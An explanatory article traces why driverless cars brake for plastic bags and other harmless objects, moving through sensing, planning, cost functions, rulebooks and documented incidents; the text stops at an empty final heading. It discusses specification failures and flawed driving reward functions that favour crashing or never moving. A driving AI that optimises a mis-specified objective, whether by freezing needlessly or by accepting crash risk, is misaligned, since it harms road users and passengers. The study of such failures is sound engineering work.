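# Self-driving cars that stop for plastic bags and other harmless objects

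## How a driverless car comes to stop for a plastic bag

In a driverless car, an automated system does all the driving, whether or not a person is on board to supervise. Several companies run these cars as taxis in American cities. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs the best-known service.

To prevent collisions, a driverless car's software treats objects in the road as things to avoid. But a car can drive over some objects, such as a plastic bag, a sheet of newspaper or dry leaves, without injury, damage or loss of control, and human drivers do it all the time. A driverless car makes a needless stop when it brakes, swerves or stands still for such an object, or for nothing at all. The driver behind may run into it, and a car that stays put blocks the street. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began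 investigating Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi unit, after notices that its cars might brake inappropriately hard or become immobile, according to documents in the AI Incident Database.

Engineers use the plastic bag as the standard example of this problem, but they disagree about what kind of mistake it illustrates. The car may be following a rule that is broader than its designers intended, it may have failed to recognise the bag, or it may have responded reasonably to real uncertainty about what was in the road.

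### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, about 30 miles an hour, when the wind blows a bag off the pavement 40 metres ahead and across the lane at one metre per second.

The car's sensors detect the bag first. Cameras record light, lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does much the same with radio waves. The computer receives a patch of pixels, a ragged cluster of laser points and perhaps little or no radar echo, none of which identifies the object as a bag.

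Perception is the software that turns this data into a list of objects. It groups the points and pixels that seem to belong together, then matches each group with a similar one from a fraction of a second earlier. This produces a track, which is a position, size, speed and heading that the software keeps updating. Bags are hard to track because they fold, fill with air and turn edge-on, so their measured size and speed jump about between updates. Perception also gives each object a type chosen from its designers' list, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. If an object fits none of these types well enough, the software keeps it and labels it "unknown".

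Next the software forecasts where each object will go. For an unknown object, a simple method is to assume it will keep moving in a straight line at its present speed. A bag moving across a 3.5-metre lane at one metre per second will be in the way for 3.5 seconds. The car will reach it in about three seconds, so the software predicts a collision.

The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. It compares the options (carry on, slow down, steer around, stop) using a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path, and discards any path that breaks a hard constraint, a rule it may never violate. If hitting a tracked object would break such a rule or score badly enough, the planner rejects carrying on. When it chooses to stop, it sends that decision to the control software, which applies the brakes.

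The planner has little time to decide. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, stops a car from that speed in about 28 metres, and hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in about 11. A car 40 metres from the bag therefore has less than a second to start braking if it is to stop gently. Waiting longer would give the sensors a closer look, but the car would have to brake much harder if the object turned out to be solid. So the planner tends to act while its information is still poor.

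If the bag is drifting, it soon leaves the lane. Its predicted path no longer crosses the car's, and the car speeds up again after a few uncomfortable seconds.

A bag lying still can hold the car indefinitely, even though every component works as before. The bag's tracked speed is zero, so the forecast leaves it where it is. Each time the planner recomputes, it finds the lane still occupied and keeps the car stopped. Stopping also cuts off new evidence, because the car no longer sees the bag from changing angles and shrinking distances. The car can move again if the wind shifts the bag, or if a gap in traffic lets it steer round the bag and its rules allow it to cross the lane line. Otherwise, it needs remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to the car's queries or suggests a path.

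The same chain can be used to sort faults. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted failures reported by companies testing in California into perception, prediction, planning and control, and added localisation (the car's estimate of its own position), system faults and a small remainder unrelated to the driving system. Faults are harder to separate on the road, because each step takes the previous one's output as given. According to a recall report filed with NHTSA in 2025, Waymo released software on August 20 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intend. In some encounters with school buses, the car's system then wrongly concluded that it was obstructing a priority vehicle, and the car drove on when it should have stayed put. This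 car stopped too little rather than too much, but anyone watching would still have blamed its decision to drive on, when the fault began in the prediction step.

### Four places where a needless stop can begin

Sometimes a driverless car brakes for an object that isn't there. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier hazard analysis of a generic robotaxi, whose list of sensor malfunctions includes a sensor that gets stuck reporting the same object. A planner that receives such a report will brake because it can't distinguish the false report from a real one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described what may have been a case of this. After some three dozen rides in Cruise's driverless taxis, he was crossing a San Francisco intersection at night when his car braked very hard halfway across, with nothing in front of it. Brooks also saw another car coming fast down the hill to his left. The software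 may have been reacting to that car, but a passenger has no way to find out.

In other cases something is there, but the car's perception system misinterprets it. The clearest examples come from slow driverless shuttle buses in bad weather. Minnesota's transport department tested one at its test site over the winter of 2017 to 2018. MnDOT (2024) reports that the bus detected falling snow, blowing snow, loose snow and, on very cold days, exhaust fumes as obstructions, which made it slow or stop. A trial at Aalto University in Finland ran for 29 days and 365 kilometres, and according to *WATonoBus* (2023), a paper on a later all-weather shuttle, snowflakes, heavy rain and even flying leaves caused frequent emergency stops. Flying leaves are about the closest thing to a drifting bag in the published trials, but these were early shuttles with simple software, so the comparison is limited. *WATonoBus*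 also says that the buses in another project, in Oslo, could not distinguish between different objects, which would mean they did not label objects at all.

A car can also stop for a harmless object it has perceived correctly, because its planner follows a rule against touching or approaching any object. A shuttle built by the French company Navya was following such a rule when it was involved in a collision with a truck in Las Vegas. According to METRO Magazine, which drew on Navya's incident report, the company had programmed the shuttle to stop 9.8 feet from any obstacle. Its sensors detected the truck at 147.6 feet and tracked it continuously as it reversed. The shuttle began to slow at 98.4 feet and had almost stopped at 10.2 feet, when the attendant on board pressed an emergency button. Eleven seconds after the shuttle came to rest, the truck's front tyre rolled into it. The sensing,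 tracking and braking all worked as Navya intended. If the shuttle applied this rule literally, it would also have stopped 9.8 feet from a plastic bag on the road, even if its sensors had identified the bag correctly.

Finally, a car may stop because it cannot determine what it is facing or what it is allowed to do. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, usually stationary state that a car enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The largest public example was caused by a power cut, not an object in the road. The power cut, in San Francisco in December 2025, knocked out traffic signals and mobile phone networks. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light, as Axios explained in *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), and many of them stopped and blocked traffic. More than 60 had to be moved, some of them from the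 path of emergency crews, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Asking a person for guidance is sensible at one dark junction, but it leaves many cars stopped in the streets when a whole district loses both power and phone service.

These causes look alike from outside the car. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) describes a man walking home from a concert in San Francisco in January 2023 who found an empty Cruise car standing in the middle of an intersection "for no apparent reason". In Chandler, Arizona, a Waymo minivan braked without visible cause one October morning and another vehicle hit it from behind. Phoenix New Times reported that the backup driver told police the van had shown a code to the effect of "stop recommended". The code shows that the software made the decision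 to stop, but not whether the cause was a ghost, a wrong label, a strict rule or uncertainty. Some well-known stories have even weaker evidence. A Waymo reportedly stood for 45 minutes at a small bridge in Venice, California, while a Christmas boat parade passed underneath, but CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025) relied on a social media post whose author guessed that the sensors were at fault. In the Motor1 article *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, the account of two Waymos that stood at an intersection for 50 minutes is likewise a complaint from a woman waiting behind them.

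### What people want, what designers write, what the car does

In software engineering, a specification is a statement of what a system should do. A driverless car's specification is spread over written requirements, traffic rules, the planner's costs and constraints, and the examples engineers use to train the perception software. The lack of a single document is part of why people repeat the same arguments about the bag without settling them.

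In 2018, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind distinguished three senses of specification, which MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* summarises as the wish, the design and the behaviour. The ideal specification is what the creators want the system to do. The design specification is what they actually put into it, which for a neural network means the objective that training optimises. The revealed specification is how the finished system behaves. Analytics India Magazine quotes the researchers as saying that the challenge is to get a system to follow its designer's true wishes instead of a poorly specified goal. They used the story of King Midas, whose wish for everything he touched to turn to gold was granted literally.

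People might want a driverless car to hurt nobody, damage nothing, and get the passenger home without fuss, while its designers might specify that it keep clear of every tracked object. Both goals lead to the same behaviour around pedestrians, trucks and walls, so the car can be tested for thousands of miles without anyone noticing a difference. If it then stops for a plastic bag because it was designed to avoid every tracked object, that is a specification failure, meaning that the system follows its specification but doesn't do what people wanted.

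A car might also stop for the bag even if its design allowed it to drive over thin plastic and paper, because its perception system could mistake the bag for a small dog. In that case, the design would reflect the intended behaviour, but the car would fail to carry it out. Rewriting the rule wouldn't help, so the engineers would need to improve the car's object recognition.

These two readings fall under different headings in AI safety research. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the field's problems into robustness, assurance and specification. Robustness concerns whether a system keeps working safely in conditions it has not met before, and a perception system's failure to handle a windblown bag belongs mainly there. Assurance is people's ability to understand and check a system. The paper treats specification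 as separate from both.

People who call stopping for the bag a specification failure can point to the Las Vegas rule, which refers to "any obstacle", although whoever wrote it presumably did not mean litter. They can add that someone chose to treat unknown objects as solid and wrote that down as a rule, so even when poor recognition causes a stop, the car is also following a rule.

Many engineers hold the opposing view, that designers give the car a broad rule to avoid everything because it cannot reliably pick out what is safe to hit. On this view, they will quickly narrow the rule once it can. Shie Mannor, who works on machine learning at the Technion in Israel, used the bag in a 2022 lecture to explain why autonomous driving remained unsolved. He argued that some things are very difficult for computers to identify. A human driver understands that a bag flying in front of the car is no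 reason to swerve into the next lane, but "computers still don't know how to make these distinctions", as Technion's *Why are autonomous cars afraid of flying plastic bags?* (2022) quotes him. His remark is evidence of how engineers framed the problem in 2022, but it is weak evidence about the cars on the road in 2026.

In principle, an experiment could show whether a needless stop was caused by faulty recognition or by the planner's rule. Engineers would take the recording of the stop, replace the label that perception gave the object with the correct one, change nothing else and run the planner again. The rule is at fault if the simulated car still stops, and recognition is at fault if it drives on.

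In practice the experiment may not give a clear result, because the correct label may not exist. If the designers' list of types has no entry for a plastic bag, perception can at best label it "unknown", however good its sensors are. The car then fails to recognise the bag because of a list that people wrote. The result can also be unclear when perception is uncertain. If it puts the chance of a bag at 95 per cent and the chance of something solid at 5, whether to brake depends on how bad it would be to hit the solid thing. A careful person with the same information might brake too, since the stop looks needless only to someone who later knows that the object was a bag.

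Even when the software is certain what an object is, that does not always settle whether the car should brake. A study by the consultants KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research concluded that it would be difficult to write software that could recognize that a child might be running after a ball bouncing into the street. The ball is as harmless as a plastic bag, but a driver brakes because of what may follow it. A car programmed to ignore soft, light objects would not brake for the ball and could hit the child.

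### Google's cars in 2014 and 2015

The KPMG conclusion comes from Johnson (2014), *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, a newspaper report on Google's early test fleet of about 20 cars, which had covered some 700,000 miles. One car met an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the street with a broom. The car stopped, and few people would call that needless with a vulnerable person moving unpredictably in front of it, but it could not start again on its own. Google's researchers conceded that the cars still shut down in situations they could not handle, and a member of staff then had to take the wheel and press the accelerator.

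Google's engineers already considered excess caution a fault in itself. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the team that wrote software fixes for problems found on the road, told Johnson that if a car always yields, "everybody will just stomp on you all day". His team had made the cars inch forward at four-way stops and follow more closely on freeways than some driving manuals advise. According to press coverage in 2014, the car also could not tell a rock from a crumpled sheet of paper. If so, the problem was recognition, and avoiding both objects was a defensible response.

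California requires companies that test driverless cars on its roads to report disengagements, when the automated system hands control to the test driver or the driver takes it. In its first report, covering September 24, 2014 to November 30, 2015, Google counted 272 disengagements in which the software detected a failure and called on the driver to take over, and 69 in which the driver stepped in for safety, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google’s Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016). Google's engineers judged that 13 of those 69 would probably have ended in a crash.

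The most common cause was what Google called a "perception discrepancy", which accounted for 119 cases, more than a third of the total. In these cases the car's sensors did not correctly identify an object. Google's example was an overhanging branch that the car took for an obstacle. *The Most Common Reasons Real Drivers Seize Control*, a press account that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog republished, describes this as a single incident, but the branch appears to have been an illustration of the category. The example doesn't show how many of the 119 cases involved harmless objects. In some, the car may have made the opposite error and misread a real hazard as harmless.

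The branch is still a good early example. It was a real object hanging above the road, and the software reported an obstacle even though the car could have passed beneath it or brushed through the twigs. Google classed the example as a perception problem. Its category for remaining "software discrepancies", which included map and calibration problems, came second.

None of these figures is a count of needless stops, because a car can brake for a bag, wait and drive on without a disengagement to report. Google also set its thresholds conservatively, because each event gave its engineers material to study, and it wrote that its objective was "not to minimize disengages". Disengagements still became less frequent quickly. Google's cars averaged about one per 1,240 miles on public roads in the first period. In 2016, under the name Waymo, the project reported 124 in 635,868 miles, or about one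 per 5,100, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*.

Later reports from the whole industry, covering 2022 and 2023, show a different mix of causes. Khan and colleagues attributed about 24 per cent of the cases with a known cause to prediction, 21 per cent to planning and 17 per cent to perception. These figures pool many companies that each describe their failures in their own way, and testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4 per cent of the reports. The change is therefore not good evidence that cars got better at perception and now struggle more with prediction. Khan and colleagues also caution that their categories mostly describe what fell short in the car's functioning and seldom the root cause.

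### How well the record documents plastic bags

There appears to be no well-documented case of a current robotaxi stopping for a plastic bag. Lectures and explanations, including Mannor's, use the bag to represent a class of objects. The documented stops were for similar things (leaves, snow, exhaust fumes, a branch) and mostly involved shuttles and test cars from years ago.

This absence is weak evidence of how often such stops happen, because the public reporting systems would miss most of them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies testing driverless cars to report any collision that causes damage, injury or death, and had received 915 such reports by January 9, 2026. Companies don't have to file a collision report when a car brakes for a bag and touches nothing. Disengagement reports cover more events in less detail. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues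 review looked at reports from 2014 to 2018. It excluded about 147,000 disengagements by two companies, partly because the reports described every takeover by a human driver with the same two words, "operator takeover".

Crashes get more attention, but even crash analyses tend to leave out why the car braked. Analysts for NHTSA reviewed 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated system had been driving within the previous 30 seconds. They coded the type of crash, the movement beforehand (stopped, slowing, turning), the location and the kind of vehicle. They list no category for what the car was braking for, so a car rear-ended after stopping for a bag would look the same in the tables as one rear-ended after stopping for a child.

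Crash reports occasionally mention debris. In February 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco slowed to a stop after its tyre touched unidentified debris. The driver behind also stopped, and two cars further back collided, according to a report to NHTSA. It is unclear from the report what the debris was or what it had done to the tyre, so the stop may or may not have been needless. Two years earlier, before dawn, another Waymo in the city was damaged when it drove into cardboard at 12 miles an hour, according to the company's report to NHTSA, although many people would expect a car to drive over cardboard.

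## Deciding what the car should avoid, and at what cost

A planner can choose between braking for a sheet of cardboard and driving over it only after engineers specify how bad each outcome would be. They need a formula that covers every object the perception system reports, because a planner lacks the common sense that lets a person told "don't hit things" ignore leaves.

### From a rule to a formula

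The Chinese technology company Baidu published one such formula. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner*, describe a planner that ran in dozens of Baidu's cars and had driven about 68,000 kilometres in tests by May 2018. It sketches many candidate paths along the road and gives each one a cost with three parts: one for abrupt steering, one for straying from the middle of the lane, and one for coming close to obstacles. The obstacle part depends on the distance between the car and the obstacle:

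- Beyond an outer limit, the obstacle costs nothing.
- Between the outer limit and a smaller safety buffer, the cost rises as the gap shrinks.
- Inside the buffer, the path incurs a single large collision cost.

The collision cost is meant to identify paths the car should not take, so in practice it works much like a hard constraint, though Fan and colleagues use that term only for traffic regulations.

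Distance is the only property of the obstacle in this formula, so a bag that reached the planner would have had the same cost as a boulder in the same place. Baidu's perception software may have removed some litter from the list before the planner received it, so the formula alone doesn't prove that a Baidu car would have stopped for a bag.

A car stands still when stopping has a lower cost than every alternative, so a large collision cost isn't enough by itself to keep it stopped. The cost of stopping is very low if nobody has assigned a penalty to it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) analyses a deliberately simple case of this kind. An imaginary car drives at a steady speed along a one-way, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear, and it brakes whenever the nearest object seems closer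 than a set distance. The safety target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. The car meets it if objects appear less than once per 100 kilometres and perception misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

This target counts every object equally and doesn't count unnecessary braking, so a sensor that always reported an obstacle would meet it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues accept that false detections could leave the car braking and reversing forever, which would make it "functionally useless, but never unsafe". It would be safe in their example because nothing follows the car on the road. They use the example for teaching and don't claim it is realistic, but it shows that a reasonable safety target can leave out much of what people want from a car.

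The usual remedy is to add a penalty for not moving. The planner in the paper *QuAD* (2024) has hand-tuned penalties for colliding with any other road user, following too closely, accelerating sharply, leaving the lane and speeding. It also penalises paths that cover less distance.

A penalty for waiting can still fail if the planner plans only a few seconds ahead. Suppose it plans eight seconds at a time, and its engineers set a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 1,000 for any collision. Waiting behind a bag then carries a penalty of 8, and driving over it a penalty of 1,000, so the car waits. The planner keeps repeating this comparison and getting the same answer. After an hour the penalties for delay add up to 3,600, but no single comparison included more than eight seconds of it. Engineers could avoid this by increasing the penalty per second the longer the car waits, or by having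 the planner estimate how long the object will stay there.

### Contact and harm

The 1,000 in that example is a penalty for contact, but people care about the harm that contact would do. Relative to a car travelling at 50 km/h, an object lying in the road has kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the speed squared. That is about 1 joule for a 10-gram bag, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and about 480 joules for a 5-kilogram rock, as much as the rock would gain in a fall of nearly ten metres. Because the car is so much heavier than either object, these figures are close to the most energy the impact could put into bending metal or breaking glass.

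Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, engineers at the driverless-car developer nuTonomy, point out in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) that a flat ban on collisions gives a car no guidance once hitting a person is unavoidable. As an example rule, they suggest scoring the outcome by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car slows down as much as it can. They had collisions with people in mind, but under the same rule driving over an empty bag scores zero, because no human body receives any energy.

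Energy is only a rough guide to harm. A 10-gram nail has the same 1 joule of energy as the bag but can flatten a tyre. A brick inside a bag adds hundreds of joules without changing the bag's appearance much. A score that counts only energy reaching human bodies also ignores a cracked radiator or a dead dog. A workable measure of harm has to combine several kinds of damage and use the perception system's estimate of what the object is.

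### When braking is worth it

Once each outcome has a cost, the planner can calculate how likely a danger must be to justify braking. The numbers below are invented, and their unit can be read as dollars.

Suppose that hard braking carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a rear-end crash costing 20,000. That risk is worth 10. Add 0.5 for delay and discomfort, and hard braking costs 10.5. Suppose also that braking fully prevents the harm ahead. Braking then pays if

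chance of danger × harm > 10.5

or, put the other way round, if the chance of danger exceeds 10.5 divided by the harm. If the danger is a rock that would do 5,000 of damage, the break-even chance is 0.21 per cent. If the danger is a person, and hitting a person costs 10 million, it is about one in a million. The price for a person is invented too, but it isn't far from official practice. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, according to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Agencies use that figure to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death.

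With these thresholds, a good deal of caution is reasonable. If the perception system estimates a 95 per cent chance that an object is a bag and a 5 per cent chance that it is a rock, the expected damage from driving on is 250, more than twenty times the cost of braking. Driving on would make sense only if the estimated chance of a bag were at least 99.8 per cent.

Small risks also add up. For example, a 0.1 per cent chance of a rock might count as 5, and a one in a million chance of a person as 10. Neither justifies hard braking alone, but their total of 15 does.

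Whether the car should brake depends on the traffic behind it as well as the object ahead. The table keeps the same made-up prices and changes only the chance of a rear-end crash.

| Traffic behind | Cost of hard braking | Brake if the chance of a rock exceeds | Brake if the chance of a person exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.01% | 1 in 20 million |
| Ordinary (1 in 2,000 chance of a crash) | 10.5 | 0.21% | about 1 in a million |
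| A vehicle very close behind (1 in 20) | 1,000.5 | 20% | about 1 in 10,000 |

A car could reasonably brake for an unidentified object on an empty road but drive over the same object when a van is following closely. The rule "brake for unknown objects" doesn't, by itself, account for traffic behind the car.

Swerving needs its own calculation, because it can take the car into another vehicle or off the road. If a sudden swerve carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash costing 500,000, its expected cost is 500. The break-even chance is then 10 per cent for the rock and 1 in 20,000 for the person. At these prices, a car should require much stronger evidence of a hazard to swerve than to brake.

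No single collision cost works for every object. If engineers set it at 10 million to protect people, then driving over a bag also costs 10 million, and the car will do almost anything to avoid it. The car will also brake hard for a one in a million chance that something is there, so brief sensor errors will keep stopping it. If they lower the cost to 5, the car will drive over bags, but the planner will also assign a lower cost to hitting a pedestrian than to braking lightly. Identifying objects with greater certainty doesn't help, because the planner applies the same cost even when the object is certain to be a bag.

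Fixed costs are nonetheless common in worked examples. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, treat planning as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is cost with the sign reversed. In one example, a car two metres wide drives down a road six metres wide with a traffic cone on it. The example assigns a cost of 10 to hitting the cone and 5 to a hard stop, so the car should stop if the chance of hitting the cone exceeds one half. The cone stands two to three metres to one side of the car's centre line, but perception places it within one metre, so the car brakes for a cone it would have missed. Li and Yang chose the numbers to show how perception errors spread into planning, so it doesn't matter for their purpose that hitting a concrete block would also have a cost of 10.

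### Ranking the rules

Many engineers are uneasy about putting harm to people and damage to paintwork on a single scale. Censi and colleagues offer an alternative called a rulebook. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score, which is zero if the outcome complies and higher the worse the violation. The engineers then rank the rules. One outcome beats another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one. When the rules form a single list, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down only to break a tie.

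In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car meets an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. The rule "not to collide with other objects" ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. That is sensible if the obstacle is a stalled truck, but the ranking gives the same result for a plastic bag, so the car would drive into the oncoming lane to avoid an impact of 1 joule. Censi and colleagues assume that the other lane is empty, but a real car has to judge that from its sensors and may be wrong.

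Another example in the paper is closer to the case of a car stuck behind a bag. The car can stop behind an obstacle, squeeze past it inside the lane, or go round it on one of two longer paths that cross the lane boundary. Four rules apply: don't get blocked, keep clear of obstacles, stay in the lane, and keep the path short. The rule against getting blocked ranks highest, so stopping is the worst choice. When nuTonomy's engineers ranked clearance above lane keeping, the planner crossed the boundary to pass a stationary vehicle. When they reversed the two rules, it stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle.

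The four paths don't include driving over the obstacle, which would often be the best choice for a bag. If an engineer added that path and put the rule against collisions at the top of the ranking, a car with oncoming traffic beside it and no room to squeeze past would stop and stay stopped, because no amount of blockage can outweigh breaking a higher-ranked rule.

The engineers could fix this by splitting the collision rule, which Censi and colleagues have already done for another reason. In their experiment, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. With a separate, higher-ranked rule for collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane. An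 engineer could split the rule again, ranking harm to people at the top and damage to property below it. Contact with harmless objects could rank below blockage or be left out.

That fixes the ranking when the car is sure the object is a bag, but not when it is unsure. A rulebook ranks outcomes without considering how likely they are. Suppose engineers extend it by putting the expected harm to people at the top. A one-in-a-billion chance that the bag is a crouching child then outranks any amount of delay, and the car stops for every bag again. To prevent this, the engineers would have to choose a level of risk low enough to treat as zero, which means deciding how much risk to accept to avoid a given delay. They could also give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum, which Censi and colleagues allow, but that brings back the single scale of costs.

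Rulebooks make disagreements easy to see because anyone can read the order of the rules. The nuTonomy production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, down to "do not scare farm animals". They treat only human safety's place at the top as settled, and argue that engineers should not set the priorities on safety and liability.

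### Proving a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, expresses the legal duty of care in mathematical terms. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes an accident and that it can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It can't guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, since others may drive into it.

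The designers took needless stops into account. One of their three goals is for the rules to produce agile driving, because an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers and block traffic. The other two are for the rules to match how people interpret the law and for engineers to be able to prove that a car follows them.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for proving safety because testing alone would take too long. It puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and assumes that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety through driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

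*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this kind, showing that cars don't collide if they follow the part of RSS that governs distance along the road. The researchers wrote that part of RSS in a form that a theorem-proving program could check. They then generated code from the verified model to look for disagreements between the model and simulated driving.

Such a proof is only as good as its list of what counts as a collision. In a simplified example, the distance a car needs to stop short of a stationary object is the distance it covers while reacting and then braking. At 13 metres per second, with half a second to react and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is about 6.5 metres plus 10.5, or 17 in all. The object's weight doesn't affect this distance. If the list includes plastic bags, proving that the car never touches a listed object also proves that it always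 stops for bags.

Engineers who use formal distances still have to decide, outside the mathematics, which objects need one, and they depend on perception to apply that decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in their safety model for planning that hardware and software work without error. They deal with sensing errors separately, in part by distinguishing those that threaten safety from those that only make the ride less comfortable. Mistaking a bag for a solid object can be either kind of error, because braking for it can be dangerous when another car is close behind.

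### Learning from other drivers

Engineers can also use behavioural cloning to avoid writing a rule for which objects are harmless. They record a skilled driver and train a neural network to do what the driver did in each situation. People drive over bags and steer round rocks, so a network trained on enough of their driving might learn the difference.

The closest published experiment, *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020), deals with objects that aren't there at all. It starts from the premise that safe systems accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real hazards. Bühler and colleagues trained two networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. One learned from a perfect map of its surroundings, and the other from a map with simulated errors, including ghost objects, and a confidence score for each object. The demonstrator knew which objects were real and drove straight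 through the ghosts, so the second network could learn which detected objects to ignore.

In the tests, ghosts appeared at random and usually lasted two or three frames. The average speed of the network that treated every report as real fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and it accelerated and braked more sharply. Discarding reports with low confidence brought the speed back to 4.0, or to 3.9 when the confidence scores were biased. The network trained with ghosts averaged 4.2 whether or not the scores were biased, as fast as the first network drove with perfect information.

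Regaining speed may have made collisions more likely. The first network had no collisions, even with ghost objects present, while every configuration that ignored some reports crashed in 5 per cent of runs. Bühler and colleagues warn that these collision figures have little statistical significance, so they don't show that regaining speed was a bad trade. The possibility is still reason for engineers to always report the collision rate alongside any reduction in needless stops.

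Ghosts flicker and tend to have low confidence scores, which helps the network recognize them. These signs don't help with a bag, which is a real object that a good sensor will detect with high confidence. To learn that bags are harmless, the network needs examples of people driving over them, and enough detail in its input to tell them from similar objects that people avoid.

The source of the demonstrations also matters. In *Driving Through Ghosts* they came from a rule-based autopilot, and in *QuAD* the networks learned to imitate the planner with the hand-tuned costs. If such a demonstrator stops for every object, the models trained on it will learn to do the same. The engineers will then still have the written rule they hoped to avoid, but in a form that is harder to inspect.

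End-to-end systems go further and use one trained network to turn sensor data directly into driving. They need no separate list of objects, so bags can't be missing from one. But the preference for stopping or driving on is spread through the network's internal settings, so nobody can look up the penalty for hitting a bag. Li and Yang add that cloned drivers often do worse when conditions differ from those in training. An unusual piece of litter is one such difference. A 2020 experiment with simulated ghosts is also weak evidence of how the larger networks companies have built since then behave around litter.

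### What published reward functions got wrong

In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, and a reward function scores each attempt. This is a cost function with the sign reversed, so its designers must also decide what to count and how much. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail, and devised eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward function.

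One check is whether a reward function scores a car that stays parked above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, as people agree it should. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

Another check is to calculate how likely a crash must be before a reward function gives a higher reward for staying parked than for driving. One of the two functions that had passed the previous check was designed for crossing intersections. It gave 1 for getting across, and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Standing still until the 20-second limit therefore gave a reward of −1. Ignoring the small deduction for time spent driving, the average reward for setting off is 1 minus 11 times the chance of a crash. The two rewards are equal when that chance is 2 in 11,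 so driving earns more than standing still even if the car crashes on 18 per cent of its trips. Knox and colleagues made their own estimate for all nine functions. Even the strictest gave a higher reward for driving than for staying parked when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

These functions made the opposite error from a car that stops for a bag, but the two errors are related. A learner that crashes often and is penalised heavily for it may learn never to move. Designers can get it moving again by cutting the penalty, which is one defence Knox and colleagues consider for the lenient penalties. They reply that designers can start with a better driver, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until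 the car drove acceptably. A penalty chosen that way reflects how well the car drove at the time, and may have little to do with how bad a collision would be.

The penalties were mostly crude. Three of the ten functions subtracted 10 for any collision. Another subtracted 50 for a collision and the same amount for running out of time. One made the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed, as kinetic energy does, but applied it equally to pedestrians and static obstacles. Only one set different penalties for different kinds of object, subtracting 100 for vehicles and pedestrians and 50 for anything else, such as trees, poles and presumably plastic bags.

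The reward function that came closest to including a penalty for harm penalized collision damage, which would be zero for a bag. This was the right thing to measure, but the designers gave it almost no weight. As Knox and colleagues list it, the largest possible damage penalty was 0.00002, while each metre of progress earned a reward of 1.

Several of the checks apply directly to the bag, although Knox and colleagues don't discuss litter. Most people would rather roll over a bag than sit behind it for ten minutes, so a reward function that ranks waiting higher fails the check on agreed preferences. A function with no penalty for waiting fails the check for missing attributes. For overlapping penalties, they advise separating harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repair costs to the car, which covers most of what a harm cost needs.

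Knox and colleagues also checked for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that tends to produce good results instead of rewarding the results themselves. They found it in 13 of the 19 publications, with examples such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane and for keeping away from other vehicles. Such habits, including keeping clear of objects, usually help, but a car that optimises hard for them will keep to them even when they don't.

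Checking for these faults is still largely manual work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which it describes as hard to carry out. Nobody can check a reward function by hand against every traffic situation, so the review suggests starting with software that generates critical scenarios automatically. To catch needless stops, that software would need to generate scenes with litter as well as near-crashes.

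### Giving the planner the correct label

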